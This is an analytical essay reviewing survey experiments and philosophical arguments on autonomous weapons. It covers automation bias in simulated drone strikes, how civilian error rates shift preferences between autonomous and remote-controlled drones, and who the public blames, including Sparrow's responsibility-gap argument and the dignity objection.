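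The cadets seem to have said one thing and done another, but there are reasons for caution. Those who wrote that they distrusted the robot may be the ones who ignored it. The groups were so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between robot and human extends about 26 percentage points either way, so one could have been considerably more persuasive than the other. No group answered the question three times without advice, so it is hard to know how many cadets would have changed their answers anyway. The cadets could see the casualty figures from the start, so the advice gave them no new facts.

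In their first answers, the cadets' median choice was to sacrifice most of the soldiers and save most of the civilians, although they were training to be soldiers themselves and this option would kill 2 million more people than the one deadliest for civilians. Many explained that soldiers had signed up for the risk. The supporters in Carpenter's survey, by contrast, talked about protecting "our troops". However, the cadets were answering in a military ethics exercise and may have given the answer they thought they should.

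The dilemma had no correct answer, so it can't show whether following a machine makes decisions worse. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with 135 university students and then with 423 American adults online. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their minds, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of drone strike damage so that they would take the task seriously.

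The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. Its opinion was random, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Went against their first identification in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
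| Correct at first | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The second row covers mistakes in both directions, including sparing people whom the participant had first taken for enemies, so it doesn't mean that the robot persuaded 62 per cent of people to kill. Participants were less likely to change their minds when they had first seen civilians. The robot's physical presence made no difference, and making it more humanlike made only a small difference. Participants who thought the robot was intelligent deferred to it more often.

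"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for this. Participants never learned whether they had been right, and the online adults rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so it was reasonable for them to change their minds. They also couldn't easily have noticed that the robot was answering at random. If a person and a robot were each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of each other, they would disagree in 42 per cent of rounds, or about five out of 12, and the random robot disagreed in six. The experiments do show that people who are unsure and get no feedback can't protect themselves against a bad adviser, and that a rule requiring a human to approve each strike may provide little protection in those conditions.

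Neither sample was military, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real targeting. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point in May 2025, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. Everyone identified a target, got advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias (relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies), and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

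Training may be the reason, since all West Point cadets learn to work with AI, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets had also had more time to get used to AI, because the public did the task earlier, in a study published in 2024. The 236 cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited.

Trusting machines less isn't always safer either. In 1988 the combat system aboard the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

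## Testing whether fewer errors overcome the aversion

Australian trainees, American war college officers and many civilians in Carpenter's survey worried that a machine would hit the wrong people. If that worry is the main reason people resist autonomous weapons, learning that a machine makes fewer such mistakes should win many of them over. It should make little difference if they object to a machine choosing its victims at all. Horowitz's 2016 experiment couldn't distinguish these explanations because he told participants about military effectiveness and the safety of American troops, but nothing about civilians.

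In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) directly varied the risk to civilians. They questioned 999 American adults on 7–9 June 2022 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They also tested whether the aversion could be explained by the concern that nobody would answer for the machine's mistakes, or by the view that killing by machine is undignified.

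### One strike and two drones

Participants read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group, in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander was choosing between two drones for the attack. A human pilot would choose the remote-controlled drone's targets, while a computer program would choose the autonomous drone's targets "without further human input". Either drone would keep the UN troops out of danger, but the strike might kill civilians mistaken for insurgents.

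Both drones protect soldiers equally well, so that can't explain a preference for either. Participants could answer "neither", but those who did still had to pick a drone. The results therefore show which drone people prefer, and Rosendorf and colleagues overstate this by calling it "support" for autonomous weapons.

Each participant read one of five versions, chosen at random.

| What participants read about the risk of hitting civilians by mistake | People | Chose the autonomous drone |
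|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 216 | 16 (7%) |
| Equal for both drones | 202 | 28 (14%) |
| Equal, and officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths | 189 | 31 (16%) |
| Modestly lower for the autonomous drone | 188 | 117 (62%) |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | 204 | 137 (67%) |

Rosendorf and colleagues report the 7 per cent and give the differences between successive groups as odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled when participants read that the risks were equal (2.01), rose about tenfold with a modest accuracy advantage (10.24), and rose slightly more with a large one (1.24). Starting from exactly 7 per cent, these ratios give about 13, 61 and 66 per cent. The percentages in the table are a little higher because the 7 per cent is rounded. The sample sizes reported for each comparison determine the group sizes, and only one set of whole numbers then reproduces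 every odds ratio. For example, 16 people choosing the autonomous drone and 200 not choosing it gives odds of 0.08, while 28 and 174 gives odds of 0.161, which is 2.01 times as high.

The tenfold rise in the odds corresponds to an increase from 14 to 62 per cent, a very large effect for a few words of information.

The rise from 62 to 67 per cent could easily be chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 14, so a larger advantage may have persuaded some more people, though far fewer than the modest one did. The doubling from 7 to 14 per cent is also uncertain, because it rests on 16 people in one group and 28 in the other. It lost statistical significance when the researchers left out people who had misremembered the stated risk, or when they weighted the sample to resemble the population.

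### How strong the aversion is

If each person chooses the autonomous drone once its accuracy advantage reaches some threshold, about 14 per cent of people need no advantage, 48 per cent need a modest one and 5 per cent need a large one. The other 33 per cent want the remote-controlled drone even when the advantage is large. These shares are rough because they come from different groups of people and assume that everybody believed the stated risks.

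If they are roughly right, the baseline aversion is widespread, but for about half of the participants it is weak, perhaps little more than a tie-breaker. The 7 per cent shows how many people lean towards the human, but gives little indication of how strongly they do.

Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people reject an algorithm that outperforms a human. Rosendorf and colleagues cite patients who preferred human doctors because they thought an algorithm couldn't account for their "unique characteristics and circumstances". By this strict definition, most of the people who chose the remote-controlled drone did not show algorithm aversion. Participants who read nothing about risk had no reason to think the autonomous drone was better, and those who read that the risks were equal gave up no accuracy by choosing the human pilot.

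The definition does fit the 38 per cent and 33 per cent who chose the remote-controlled drone even though it was more likely to hit civilians. Even these figures may be too high, because some participants may have doubted or overlooked the stated risks, and the main analysis included people who later failed to recall them.

In earlier experiments, people turned against an algorithm after watching it make a mistake, and they forgave human mistakes more easily. The participants here saw errors only as a percentage. News footage of a family that an autonomous drone had killed might outweigh a low error rate, but none of the five versions tested that.

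On Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected to Horowitz that praise for a weapon doesn't measure conscience. That objection is weaker here, because a lower risk of killing villagers is itself a moral reason to choose a weapon.

Rosendorf and colleagues, like Horowitz, never tested a case in which the autonomous weapon performed worse. But they couldn't have learned much about that case from a forced choice between drones, because only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone to begin with, and that share could hardly have fallen further.

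### The errors people assumed

To find out what people believe without being given figures, Rosendorf and colleagues showed the no-information version to 300 other Americans and asked how likely each drone was to misidentify its target. The average estimate was about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. Anyone who believes this and cares about the villagers should choose the remote-controlled drone, whatever they think about machines killing people.

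These estimates are very pessimistic for both drones. When the researchers designed the main experiment, they drew on data suggesting that about one in eight people killed in US drone strikes was a civilian. The share of civilian deaths differs from the risk of misidentifying a target, but the contrast suggests that many people think drone strikes go wrong more often than they do.

People who thought the autonomous drone less risky were more likely to choose it, and the odds changed by about 3.6 per cent for each percentage point of difference in estimated risk. The researchers' description of their measure implies the opposite, but it is clear from their discussion which direction they meant. Closing the 18-point gap would multiply the odds by about 1.9, close to the 2.01 in the main experiment, where participants read that the risks were equal.

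Together, the two results suggest that people's pessimism about the machine explains a small part of the baseline aversion. Without that pessimism, about 86 per cent still choose the remote-controlled drone. Among the 300, most of those who thought the drones equally risky also preferred the human pilot.

Errors seem to play a bigger role in the reasons participants wrote down. Most people in the no-information group who chose the remote-controlled drone mentioned errors, often saying that a person would be better at telling insurgents from civilians. But someone can sincerely give that reason and keep the same preference when it no longer applies. Other answers had nothing to do with accuracy. One participant wrote that if the drone was going to kill people, this "needs to be done by human hands".

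### Accountable officers

In one of the equal-risk versions, participants also read that officers in the chain of command were responsible for minimising the risk to civilians and would be held accountable if the strike killed civilians unlawfully. Sixteen per cent of this group chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14 per cent of those who read only that the risks were equal. The difference is not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.22, p = 0.48). The confidence interval, from about 5 points lower to 10 points higher, excludes an effect close to that of accuracy but not a modest one. Rosendorf and colleagues repeated the comparison in a larger survey and again found no significant effect.

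In the experiment, information about errors swayed people far more than a promise of accountability did. Responsibility had seemed to matter more in ordinary polls. Stop Killer Robots reports that among opponents in the 2020 Ipsos poll, 53 per cent said the weapons would be unaccountable and 42 per cent said they might fail technically. The difference may come from how the researchers asked. Ipsos gave people a list of reasons, and "unaccountable" is easy to tick on a list. In the experiment's no-information group, only 8 of 216 people brought up responsibility themselves.

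In the larger survey, of 1,037 Americans, many people saw a problem with accountability when it was pointed out to them. Fifty-seven per cent thought it harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than by a remote-controlled one, and 55 per cent thought it harder to assign moral responsibility. Yet people who held these beliefs were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone.

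However, reading about accountable officers did not significantly change how hard people thought it would be to hold someone accountable. Participants may have doubted that the officers would really be punished, or assumed all along that somebody would be. The experiment therefore shows that one reassuring statement didn't help, but it is weaker evidence about a reassurance that people believe. The officers would also answer for the strike whichever drone the commander chose, so mentioning them could at most remove a disadvantage of the autonomous drone.

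### Concern for dignity

The philosophical claim that a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity doesn't depend on accuracy, so Rosendorf and colleagues didn't try to vary dignity in the scenario. Instead, a month later, they went back to the same participants, 836 of whom answered, and measured how much each cared about it. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 6, with three statements:

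- Even terrorists should be treated with dignity.
- Only humans should be allowed to kill other humans.
- A proposed machine that would execute prisoners autonomously would violate their dignity more seriously.

People with a higher average were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The link was statistically significant with and without controls for political orientation and attitudes to robots, but not when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population.

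The statement that only humans should kill humans almost repeats the objection to autonomous weapons, so it isn't surprising that people who agreed with it tended to avoid the autonomous drone. But the statement about terrorists applies equally to both drones. An average of such different items is hard to interpret.

Concern for dignity was no longer significantly linked to people's choices in the two groups told that the autonomous drone was more accurate. Rosendorf and colleagues conclude that people are willing to put such concerns aside to spare civilians. That is plausible, but each group had only about 170 people by then, so the study could have missed a weaker link. People who chose the more accurate drone may also still care about dignity but think the villagers' lives matter more.

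In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone or the other. Rosendorf and colleagues take this to mean that people find both deaths equally undignified, but someone who finds neither undignified would give the same answer. The online civilians in the Dutch-led experiment had answered much the same way.

But 41 per cent in the same survey thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill than for a human pilot to. These people were more likely to choose the remote-controlled drone, but people who thought death by program was less dignified were no more likely to do so. No participant in the main experiment used the word "dignity" in explaining their choice, though some wrote that humans have compassion and computers don't. Ordinary people may share part of the moral objection without using the philosophers' term for it, so a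 poll with questions only about "dignity" could miss them.

Rosendorf and colleagues recommend that campaigners combine the argument about errors with the moral one, because a campaign that relies on errors may stop persuading people if the machines improve. They also predict that the public will support autonomous weapons if these prove better at telling civilians from targets. Their data support a narrower prediction, that most Americans would then prefer these weapons to remote-controlled drones for a strike that will happen either way.

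### Four countries and two kinds of enemy

The Nigerian scenario was limited to American respondents and a terrorist enemy. The three researchers and Anja Dahlmann addressed both limits in *Mind over Metal*, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in February 2026. They ran a preregistered experiment, with its design and hypotheses recorded in advance, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Participants read different information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and the enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

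Support was higher in China than in the other three countries, but people in all four responded similarly to the risk information, according to the research centre's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* The enemy's identity had no significant effect. So the American reaction to accuracy in 2022 was probably not specific to Americans or to people thinking about terrorists.

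The Chinese result agrees with the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, in which Chinese respondents also rated the autonomous defence system more highly than Americans and Germans did. In both studies, comparisons within a country are stronger evidence than comparisons between countries, partly because Chinese respondents may be cautious about criticising weapons that their own government might build.

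The experiment varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, but the respondents' side had a good cause in both cases, so it can't show how people would judge the weapon in an unjust war. Its finding that the enemy's identity had no effect therefore doesn't contradict Sagan and Valentino, who found that people judged soldiers in Eastland very differently depending on who had started the war.

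### Weapons that people reject even when they work better

Accuracy changed many people's minds about autonomous drones, but better performance doesn't always overcome an aversion to a weapon. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, studied six kinds of weapon: nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional and cyber. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to compare possible US strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory, in a war in which both countries were fighting Japan.

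Each participant saw ten pairs of strikes. Four features varied at random: the country, the weapon, the chance of success (95 or 65 per cent) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters, averaged over the others, because the features vary independently.

The expected number of deaths mattered most to participants, who also preferred strikes that were more likely to succeed. But the type of weapon made a difference even when deaths and the chance of success were the same. Participants liked cyber attacks best, then conventional weapons, and disliked nuclear weapons most. When a nuclear strike was 30 percentage points more likely to succeed than a non-nuclear one, 76 per cent still chose the non-nuclear strike to avoid a weapon they found unacceptable.

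By contrast, 62 per cent chose an autonomous drone when it modestly reduced the risk to civilians. This suggests that the aversion to autonomous weapons is much weaker than the aversion to nuclear ones, but the comparison is only an analogy because Allison and colleagues didn't include autonomous weapons. They also varied the chance of destroying the factory, whereas Rosendorf and colleagues varied the chance of killing the wrong people, and someone might give up a principle to save civilians but not to improve the odds of military success. Still, Allison and colleagues found that people often preferred strikes with accepted weapons even when strikes with weapons they disliked would kill fewer people.

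The number of options may also matter. In an influential 2013 experiment, Americans preferred more effective nuclear strikes to less effective conventional ones, and Allison and colleagues suggest that their own result differs partly because their participants had more alternatives. Rosendorf and colleagues offered only two drones that differed in one clear way. That is a good way to test whether accuracy matters, but it may make the aversion look easier to overcome than it would if participants could also choose, say, a piloted aircraft or a ground raid.

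### Whose mistakes the researchers varied

The 2022 experiment involved only one kind of mistake. American participants imagined a drone serving a force that included American troops, and the drone might mistake Nigerian villagers for insurgents. Autonomous systems can also hit their own side, and Rosendorf and colleagues mention incidents in which the Patriot missile-defence system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. They didn't test how participants would react to a drone that endangered UN soldiers in this way, though the Australian trainees' worries about safety suggest that some people would have minded a great deal.

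Nobody in the experiment answered as a villager. A villager would presumably want fewer mistakes too, and has much more at stake than someone reading about her online. The American participants could take the error rates as given, but she would have good reason to question them, because they come from the force about to attack her village. The scenario described the rates as data from previous operations, and whoever decides after a strike which of the dead were insurgents also decides the error rate.

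She might also ask how many strikes there will be. In an invented example, a force with remote-controlled drones carries out 10 strikes a month, of which 12 per cent, or 1.2 a month, hit civilians by mistake. It switches to autonomous drones and the error rate falls to 4 per cent. But the force no longer needs a pilot for each drone, so it carries out 40 strikes a month, of which 1.6 hit civilians. The commander can truthfully announce that the error rate has fallen by two-thirds, even though the number of mistaken strikes has risen by a third.

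The 2022 experiment couldn't detect this, because it concerned a single strike that would happen whichever drone people chose. In their larger survey, Rosendorf and colleagues asked whether autonomous drones would make leaders feel less constrained about using force in future. The answers did not significantly predict which drone people chose, though that analysis covered only about 160 people.

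## Finding out whom people would hold accountable

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a promise to hold officers accountable for unlawful deaths made no clear difference to which drone Americans chose. The promise assumed that an officer could fairly be held accountable, which opponents of autonomous weapons doubt. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) asked whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the robot itself would be taken to court after an unlawful attack. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, Human Rights Watch saw no plausible solution and therefore called for a complete ban.

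Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when a machine causes a wrongful death and nobody can fairly hold any human responsible. Whether such gaps exist is a moral question that surveys can't settle. Surveys can show whom people blame, though, and that may be somebody the philosophers would excuse.

### Sparrow's argument

The best-known account of the responsibility gap for weapons comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's article *Killer Robots* (2007). Kneer and Christen set it out in detail in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) before testing it on the public. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has its own reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources,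 or wanted revenge for destroyed robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

The argument then goes through the candidates for blame:

1. Fair blame requires control. If a wheel comes off a car, the driver isn't to blame for the crash, provided that she drove responsibly, had the car checked and couldn't have foreseen the fault.
2. The programmer lacked control. The aircraft learns from experience, so its makers neither chose this attack nor could have predicted it.
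3. The commander lacked control too. She sent the aircraft out, but it made its own decision about the column. Sparrow compares blaming people in these positions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
4. The aircraft can't take the blame. Sparrow thinks that only something that can be punished can be morally responsible, that punishment means making a wrongdoer suffer, and that machines can't suffer.

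Sparrow argues that nobody can be responsible for the deaths autonomous weapons cause. He adds a premise from just war theory, that an army can fight justly only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concludes that states must not develop or use these weapons.

A weapon can count as autonomous while doing far less than Sparrow's imaginary aircraft. A sentry gun doesn't act for reasons, and the commander who switches it on knows roughly what it will do. The drone that killed Tetiana Bubynets in Zaporizhzhia flew to a gas station that people had picked. For weapons like these, the claim that the commander lacked control is much weaker. But other philosophers have argued that a system can be too complex or opaque to predict even if it learns nothing after leaving the factory, so Sparrow's argument may apply to more than his aircraft.

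### Which step each reply denies

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the commander does have control. She doesn't choose the victims, but she influences whether the weapon harms anyone, and he argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. He and Sparrow disagree about how much control blame requires. Sparrow is right about his aircraft if blame requires control over the particular attack, but not if control over the launch is enough.

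Sparrow excuses the commander because the weapon is unpredictable. A related reply is that a commander who knows this and launches it anyway is reckless with other people's lives, much as a drunk driver is reckless even though he doesn't choose whom he hits. Wood (2024) holds that in almost all cases one or more people are "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying the weapon and for what follows.

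The words "almost all" allow for exceptions. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes the hard case, in which everyone involved does what they reasonably can to foresee failures, but the weapon still attacks indiscriminately because of an unpredictable interaction with its surroundings. The charge of recklessness fails because nobody was reckless. Under Himmelreich's reply, the commander might still be responsible, but many people would think it harsh to punish her.

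Another reply is that armies already share responsibility, the central idea of HCSS's *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025). Even when a human pilot drops the bomb, analysts have proposed the target, planners have chosen the time, and somebody in a ministry has bought the bomb. None of them controls the whole attack, but each can bear part of the responsibility for it. This reply drops Sparrow's assumption that blame is fair only if it falls on one person who controlled the outcome. It is better at explaining how people can share responsibility than who should face the consequences, and an army that spreads responsibility this widely may end up disciplining no one.

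Two more replies accept that gaps may occur. According to Kneer and Christen, Simpson and Müller belong to a group who think that the benefits of such weapons can outweigh the gaps. Königs says pessimists must show why a gap would matter, not only that one exists. Both replies question the premise that a just war needs somebody to be responsible for every death. Human soldiers also kill civilians through reasonable mistakes for which nobody deserves punishment, yet few people conclude that war with human soldiers is always unjust. A defender of Sparrow could answer that such cases are exceptions in a system that usually holds someone responsible, whereas autonomous weapons would make them routine. How routine would depend on how often the weapons surprised careful commanders, which nobody knows yet.

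None of the philosophers who give these replies claims that the machine itself is to blame. Kneer and Christen treat this as the one point on which all the philosophers agree, but the public disagrees with the philosophers about it.

### The general and the AI pilot

Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after attention checks (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Everyone read a version of Sparrow's story, in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but its pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot was Woods, an experienced human, for a random half of the participants and EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions", for the rest. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for it, both causally and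 morally.

Participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions, but their judgments of responsibility differed considerably. The table gives the size of each difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Difference in moral responsibility | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
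| Human pilot rated above AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General rated higher when he sent the AI pilot | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The AI got less blame than Woods, the human pilot, but its average rating was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany and close to the middle in Japan. The general got more blame for sending the AI than for sending Woods, but still less than Woods himself. When Kneer and Christen averaged the blame ratings for the pilot (human or AI) and the general, they found no significant difference between the two versions. With about 150 people reading each version, they could have missed a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

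Less responsibility falls on people in the AI version, even though the total stays the same. Part of that total is now assigned to a machine that no court can try, and the only human in that version received less blame than the human pilot did.

People who blamed the general weren't necessarily disagreeing with Sparrow, either. They may have thought he should have known better than to trust EMEX2, which is the recklessness reply. To test the hard case, the story would have to make clear that the general had taken every reasonable precaution.

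The article's title refers to "retributive dispositions", but the researchers asked about responsibility, not punishment. The idea that people want to punish somebody comes from the philosopher John Danaher, who in 2016 predicted a "retribution gap", in which people would want to punish somebody but nobody would deserve it. Kneer and Christen regard their results as support for him. The results fit his prediction, but a person can call a general responsible and want an explanation or a resignation from him without wanting him in prison. In one passage, Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command when a machine is involved, which is the opposite of what they found for the general.

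### Blaming the operator

In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) studied blame lower in the chain of command. They ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how much control a human or the machine had, and asked how much blame the drone's operator deserved when a mistake killed civilians. As the machine's autonomy rose, the operator's share of blame fell, and so did people's trust in one another. Trust in the weapon's reliability hardly changed.

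The last result is a little surprising, since the Americans in Rosendorf and colleagues' study expected the autonomous drone to make more mistakes. These participants estimated both error rates one after the other, which may have encouraged them to give different estimates.

Lower blame for the operator makes sense morally, because an operator who chose nothing has done less, but it doesn't show who or what is blamed instead. Kneer and Christen's results suggest that some of the blame shifts to the commander and some to the machine. However, that inference combines two different experiments, since Kneer and Christen described a pilot who committed a war crime on purpose, whereas Zwald and colleagues asked about a mistake. Walsh's 2015 survey experiment on political accountability had a similar result when such weapons were much more hypothetical. His respondents still held political and military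 leaders responsible when the weapons were autonomous, and also gave some responsibility to the people who had designed and programmed them.

### The same rules, different blame

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked whether people hold machines and humans to different rules. Their scenario, adapted from the film *Eye in the Sky*, involves a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike, but a child enters the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or a disembodied AI must decide what to do, and either launches the missile or cancels the strike. The researchers recruited 720 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for the first study, and 549 and 556 for two more.

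When asked beforehand what should happen, similar shares of people wanted the pilot (83 per cent), the AI (83 per cent) and the drone (80 per cent) to launch the strike. Yet people blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling it, and somewhat less for launching it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the extra blame for cancelling rather than launching was about 14 points greater for the pilot than for the machines in the first study and about 19 points greater in the second. These are small effects (*d* = 0.22 and 0.26).

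Malle and colleagues think that people give the pilot an excuse they don't give the machine. He belongs to a chain of command that has approved the launch, so he is following orders if he fires and defying them if he doesn't. The third study weakly supports this. When the pilot had full authority to decide for himself, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). When the researchers used the word "autonomous" only at the drone's first mention, the difference between pilot and drone was no longer significant. Malle and Scheutz add in a later book chapter, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021), that people can see why the pilot acted as he did because they can imagine being him, which they can't do with the machine.

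These figures leave out people who rejected the idea of judging a machine morally. In the first study, Malle and colleagues excluded people who wrote things like "it's a machine", which was 29 per cent of participants who read about the AI and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone. Most of the people excluded gave the machine little or no blame. The results therefore describe only people willing to judge a machine morally, about half of the drone sample. Excluding people only from the machine versions also weakens the randomisation, since those who remain may differ from those who read about the pilot.

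Whether people blame humans and machines differently also depends on the scenario. Scheutz and Malle gave 199 people an earlier dilemma, in which a repairman or a repair robot can divert a runaway mine train so that it kills one miner and saves four. People blamed diverting the train more than doing nothing (42 points against 22), equally for the repairman and the robot. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that 195 Chinese students, given a similar dilemma with a railway worker, blamed an AI more than a human (44 against 32), whichever choice was made. When the choice was whether to push a man off a footbridge, people blamed the human and the AI about equally. According to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), most research finds that people blame AI systems more than other machines and less than humans. That is probably as much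 as one can say in general, so a claim that the public "blames the robot" should specify the scenario.

### What lost blame means to each side

A drone operator on the using side has an obvious reason to welcome the pattern that Zwald and colleagues found. If an autonomous weapon hits a bus, the public will blame her less, and she may blame herself less. Her commander would be blamed more, at least if people react as they did to General Smith. Autonomy therefore relieves the junior ranks but may expose the senior ones, unless they can persuade the public that the machine was responsible.

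Some evidence suggests that people might escape blame by delegating decisions to machines. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they had delegated a task to a machine than to a person. They also repeat Danaher's warning that manufacturers and users could exploit people's readiness to blame robots. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) similarly suggests that people may prefer cars for which the public would blame the machine after a crash, or even learn not to correct the machine's errors, though the study didn't observe drivers doing this. An officer who approves a weapon's targets could have the same incentive, but this goes further beyond the data. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that command responsibility stays with humans, and that the real danger is that leaders may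 feel a strike isn't quite their own.

Blaming the machine does very little for people on the receiving side. A widow can't question it or see it punished. If the commander took reasonable care, she may find that nobody answers for her husband's death in any way she recognises.

That last claim is an inference. Zwald and colleagues surveyed the American public, Malle and colleagues told their story from the viewpoint of the team carrying out the strike, and Kneer and Christen's participants judged a war between two unnamed countries, in a story that begins with the general's orders. None of these studies asked people to respond as the dead soldiers' families or the child's parents. The nearest evidence is the Russian experiment, in which people rated their own side's actors and the enemy's almost equally responsible. So the two sides might agree about who is responsible but differ in how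 much they mind when nobody is. A survey could test that by asking each side how important it is that someone is held accountable, and what that should involve.

Kneer and Christen, drawing on other philosophers, distinguish three things that "answering" can mean: blame, an explanation of what happened, and an explanation that public bodies owe to citizens. A family can learn why a missile came without anyone being convicted, or the reverse. People who tell a pollster that they want accountability may mean any of these.

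Remote control does not guarantee accountability either. Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, argue that calling the civilian deaths from American drone campaigns "honest errors" wrongly excuses the people involved. Those drones had human operators, so if nobody was held accountable to the victims' families even then, the families would lose less from autonomy than Sparrow's argument suggests. The fairer complaint would be against armies that excuse themselves whatever weapon they use.

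Still, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that the wish to see somebody punished can't justify retribution when a robot does harm and nobody is clearly to blame. Otherwise, a lieutenant could be punished just because a family wanted someone punished and he was the nearest person.

### One wrongful strike under three kinds of control

In an invented case, an army is hunting rocket launchers along a road at dawn. It destroys a minibus with irrigation pipes on the roof, killing seven farm workers. Suppose first that an army test a month earlier had shown that pipes on a roof look like launch tubes on infrared video to both people and software, and that the brigade commander had read the report and changed nothing.

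Under remote control, a pilot watches the minibus for a minute and fires. The commander is to blame for ignoring the test. The pilot may also be to blame if she had time to wait for daylight but didn't.

Under human approval, software marks the minibus and an officer has ten seconds to accept or refuse. The decision is formally his, but he is worse placed than the pilot to spot the pipes, and experiments by Holbrook and colleagues showed that unsure people readily defer to a machine. Most of the blame belongs to the commander, especially if she also set the ten-second limit. But an army looking for a culprit will find the officer first because his name is on the approval.

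Under full autonomy, the weapon patrols the road and attacks the minibus on its own, and nobody sees the minibus before it explodes. The commander's guilt is, if anything, clearer than before, because she knew about the fault and removed the last person who might have caught it. The officials who approved the weapon and the company that made it may share the blame if they also knew about the fault.

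Now suppose that there was no test, and that nobody could reasonably have expected the mistake.

| Who controls the weapon | Commander ignored the test | Nobody could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot chooses the target | Commander, and the pilot if she was careless | Nobody, but the pilot can explain why she fired |
| Officer approves the target | Commander, and the officer if he had a real chance to refuse | Nobody, though the officer is an easy scapegoat |
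| Weapon chooses the target | Commander, and anyone else who knew of the fault | Nobody, and no person decided to attack this minibus |

No row in the right-hand column has anyone to blame, so deaths without a culprit aren't unique to autonomous weapons. But an investigator can ask a pilot who decided to kill these seven people what she saw. With an autonomous weapon, the closest equivalent is its stored data. That data can be better evidence than a pilot's memory, and it helped the investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike, but the army that launched the weapon will usually hold the records.

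An army could narrow the responsibility gap by naming, before each launch, an officer who will answer for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow would object that this blames somebody for events beyond their control, and he'd be right about criminal guilt. But the officer could accept the post knowing its terms, and the penalty could be loss of command. Navies do something similar when they remove a captain whose ship ran aground while he was asleep.

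## Weighing the objection that being killed by a machine violates dignity

Naming an officer who will answer for a weapon helps only after something has gone wrong, but many critics object to autonomous weapons even when nothing has. Their dignity objection is that being killed by a machine's decision wrongs the victim, however accurate the machine is, because no person decided on his death. On this view, an army wrongs an enemy soldier when its autonomous weapon kills him, even if the laws of war allow the army to kill him and nobody else is harmed.

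Philosophers call objections of this kind deontological. Under the test that Skerker, Purves and Jenkins give in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a deontological objection still counts against the weapon even if using it would win a just war with the fewest deaths among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own troops. The worry that a machine will shoot the wrong people fails this test, because a better machine would remove it.

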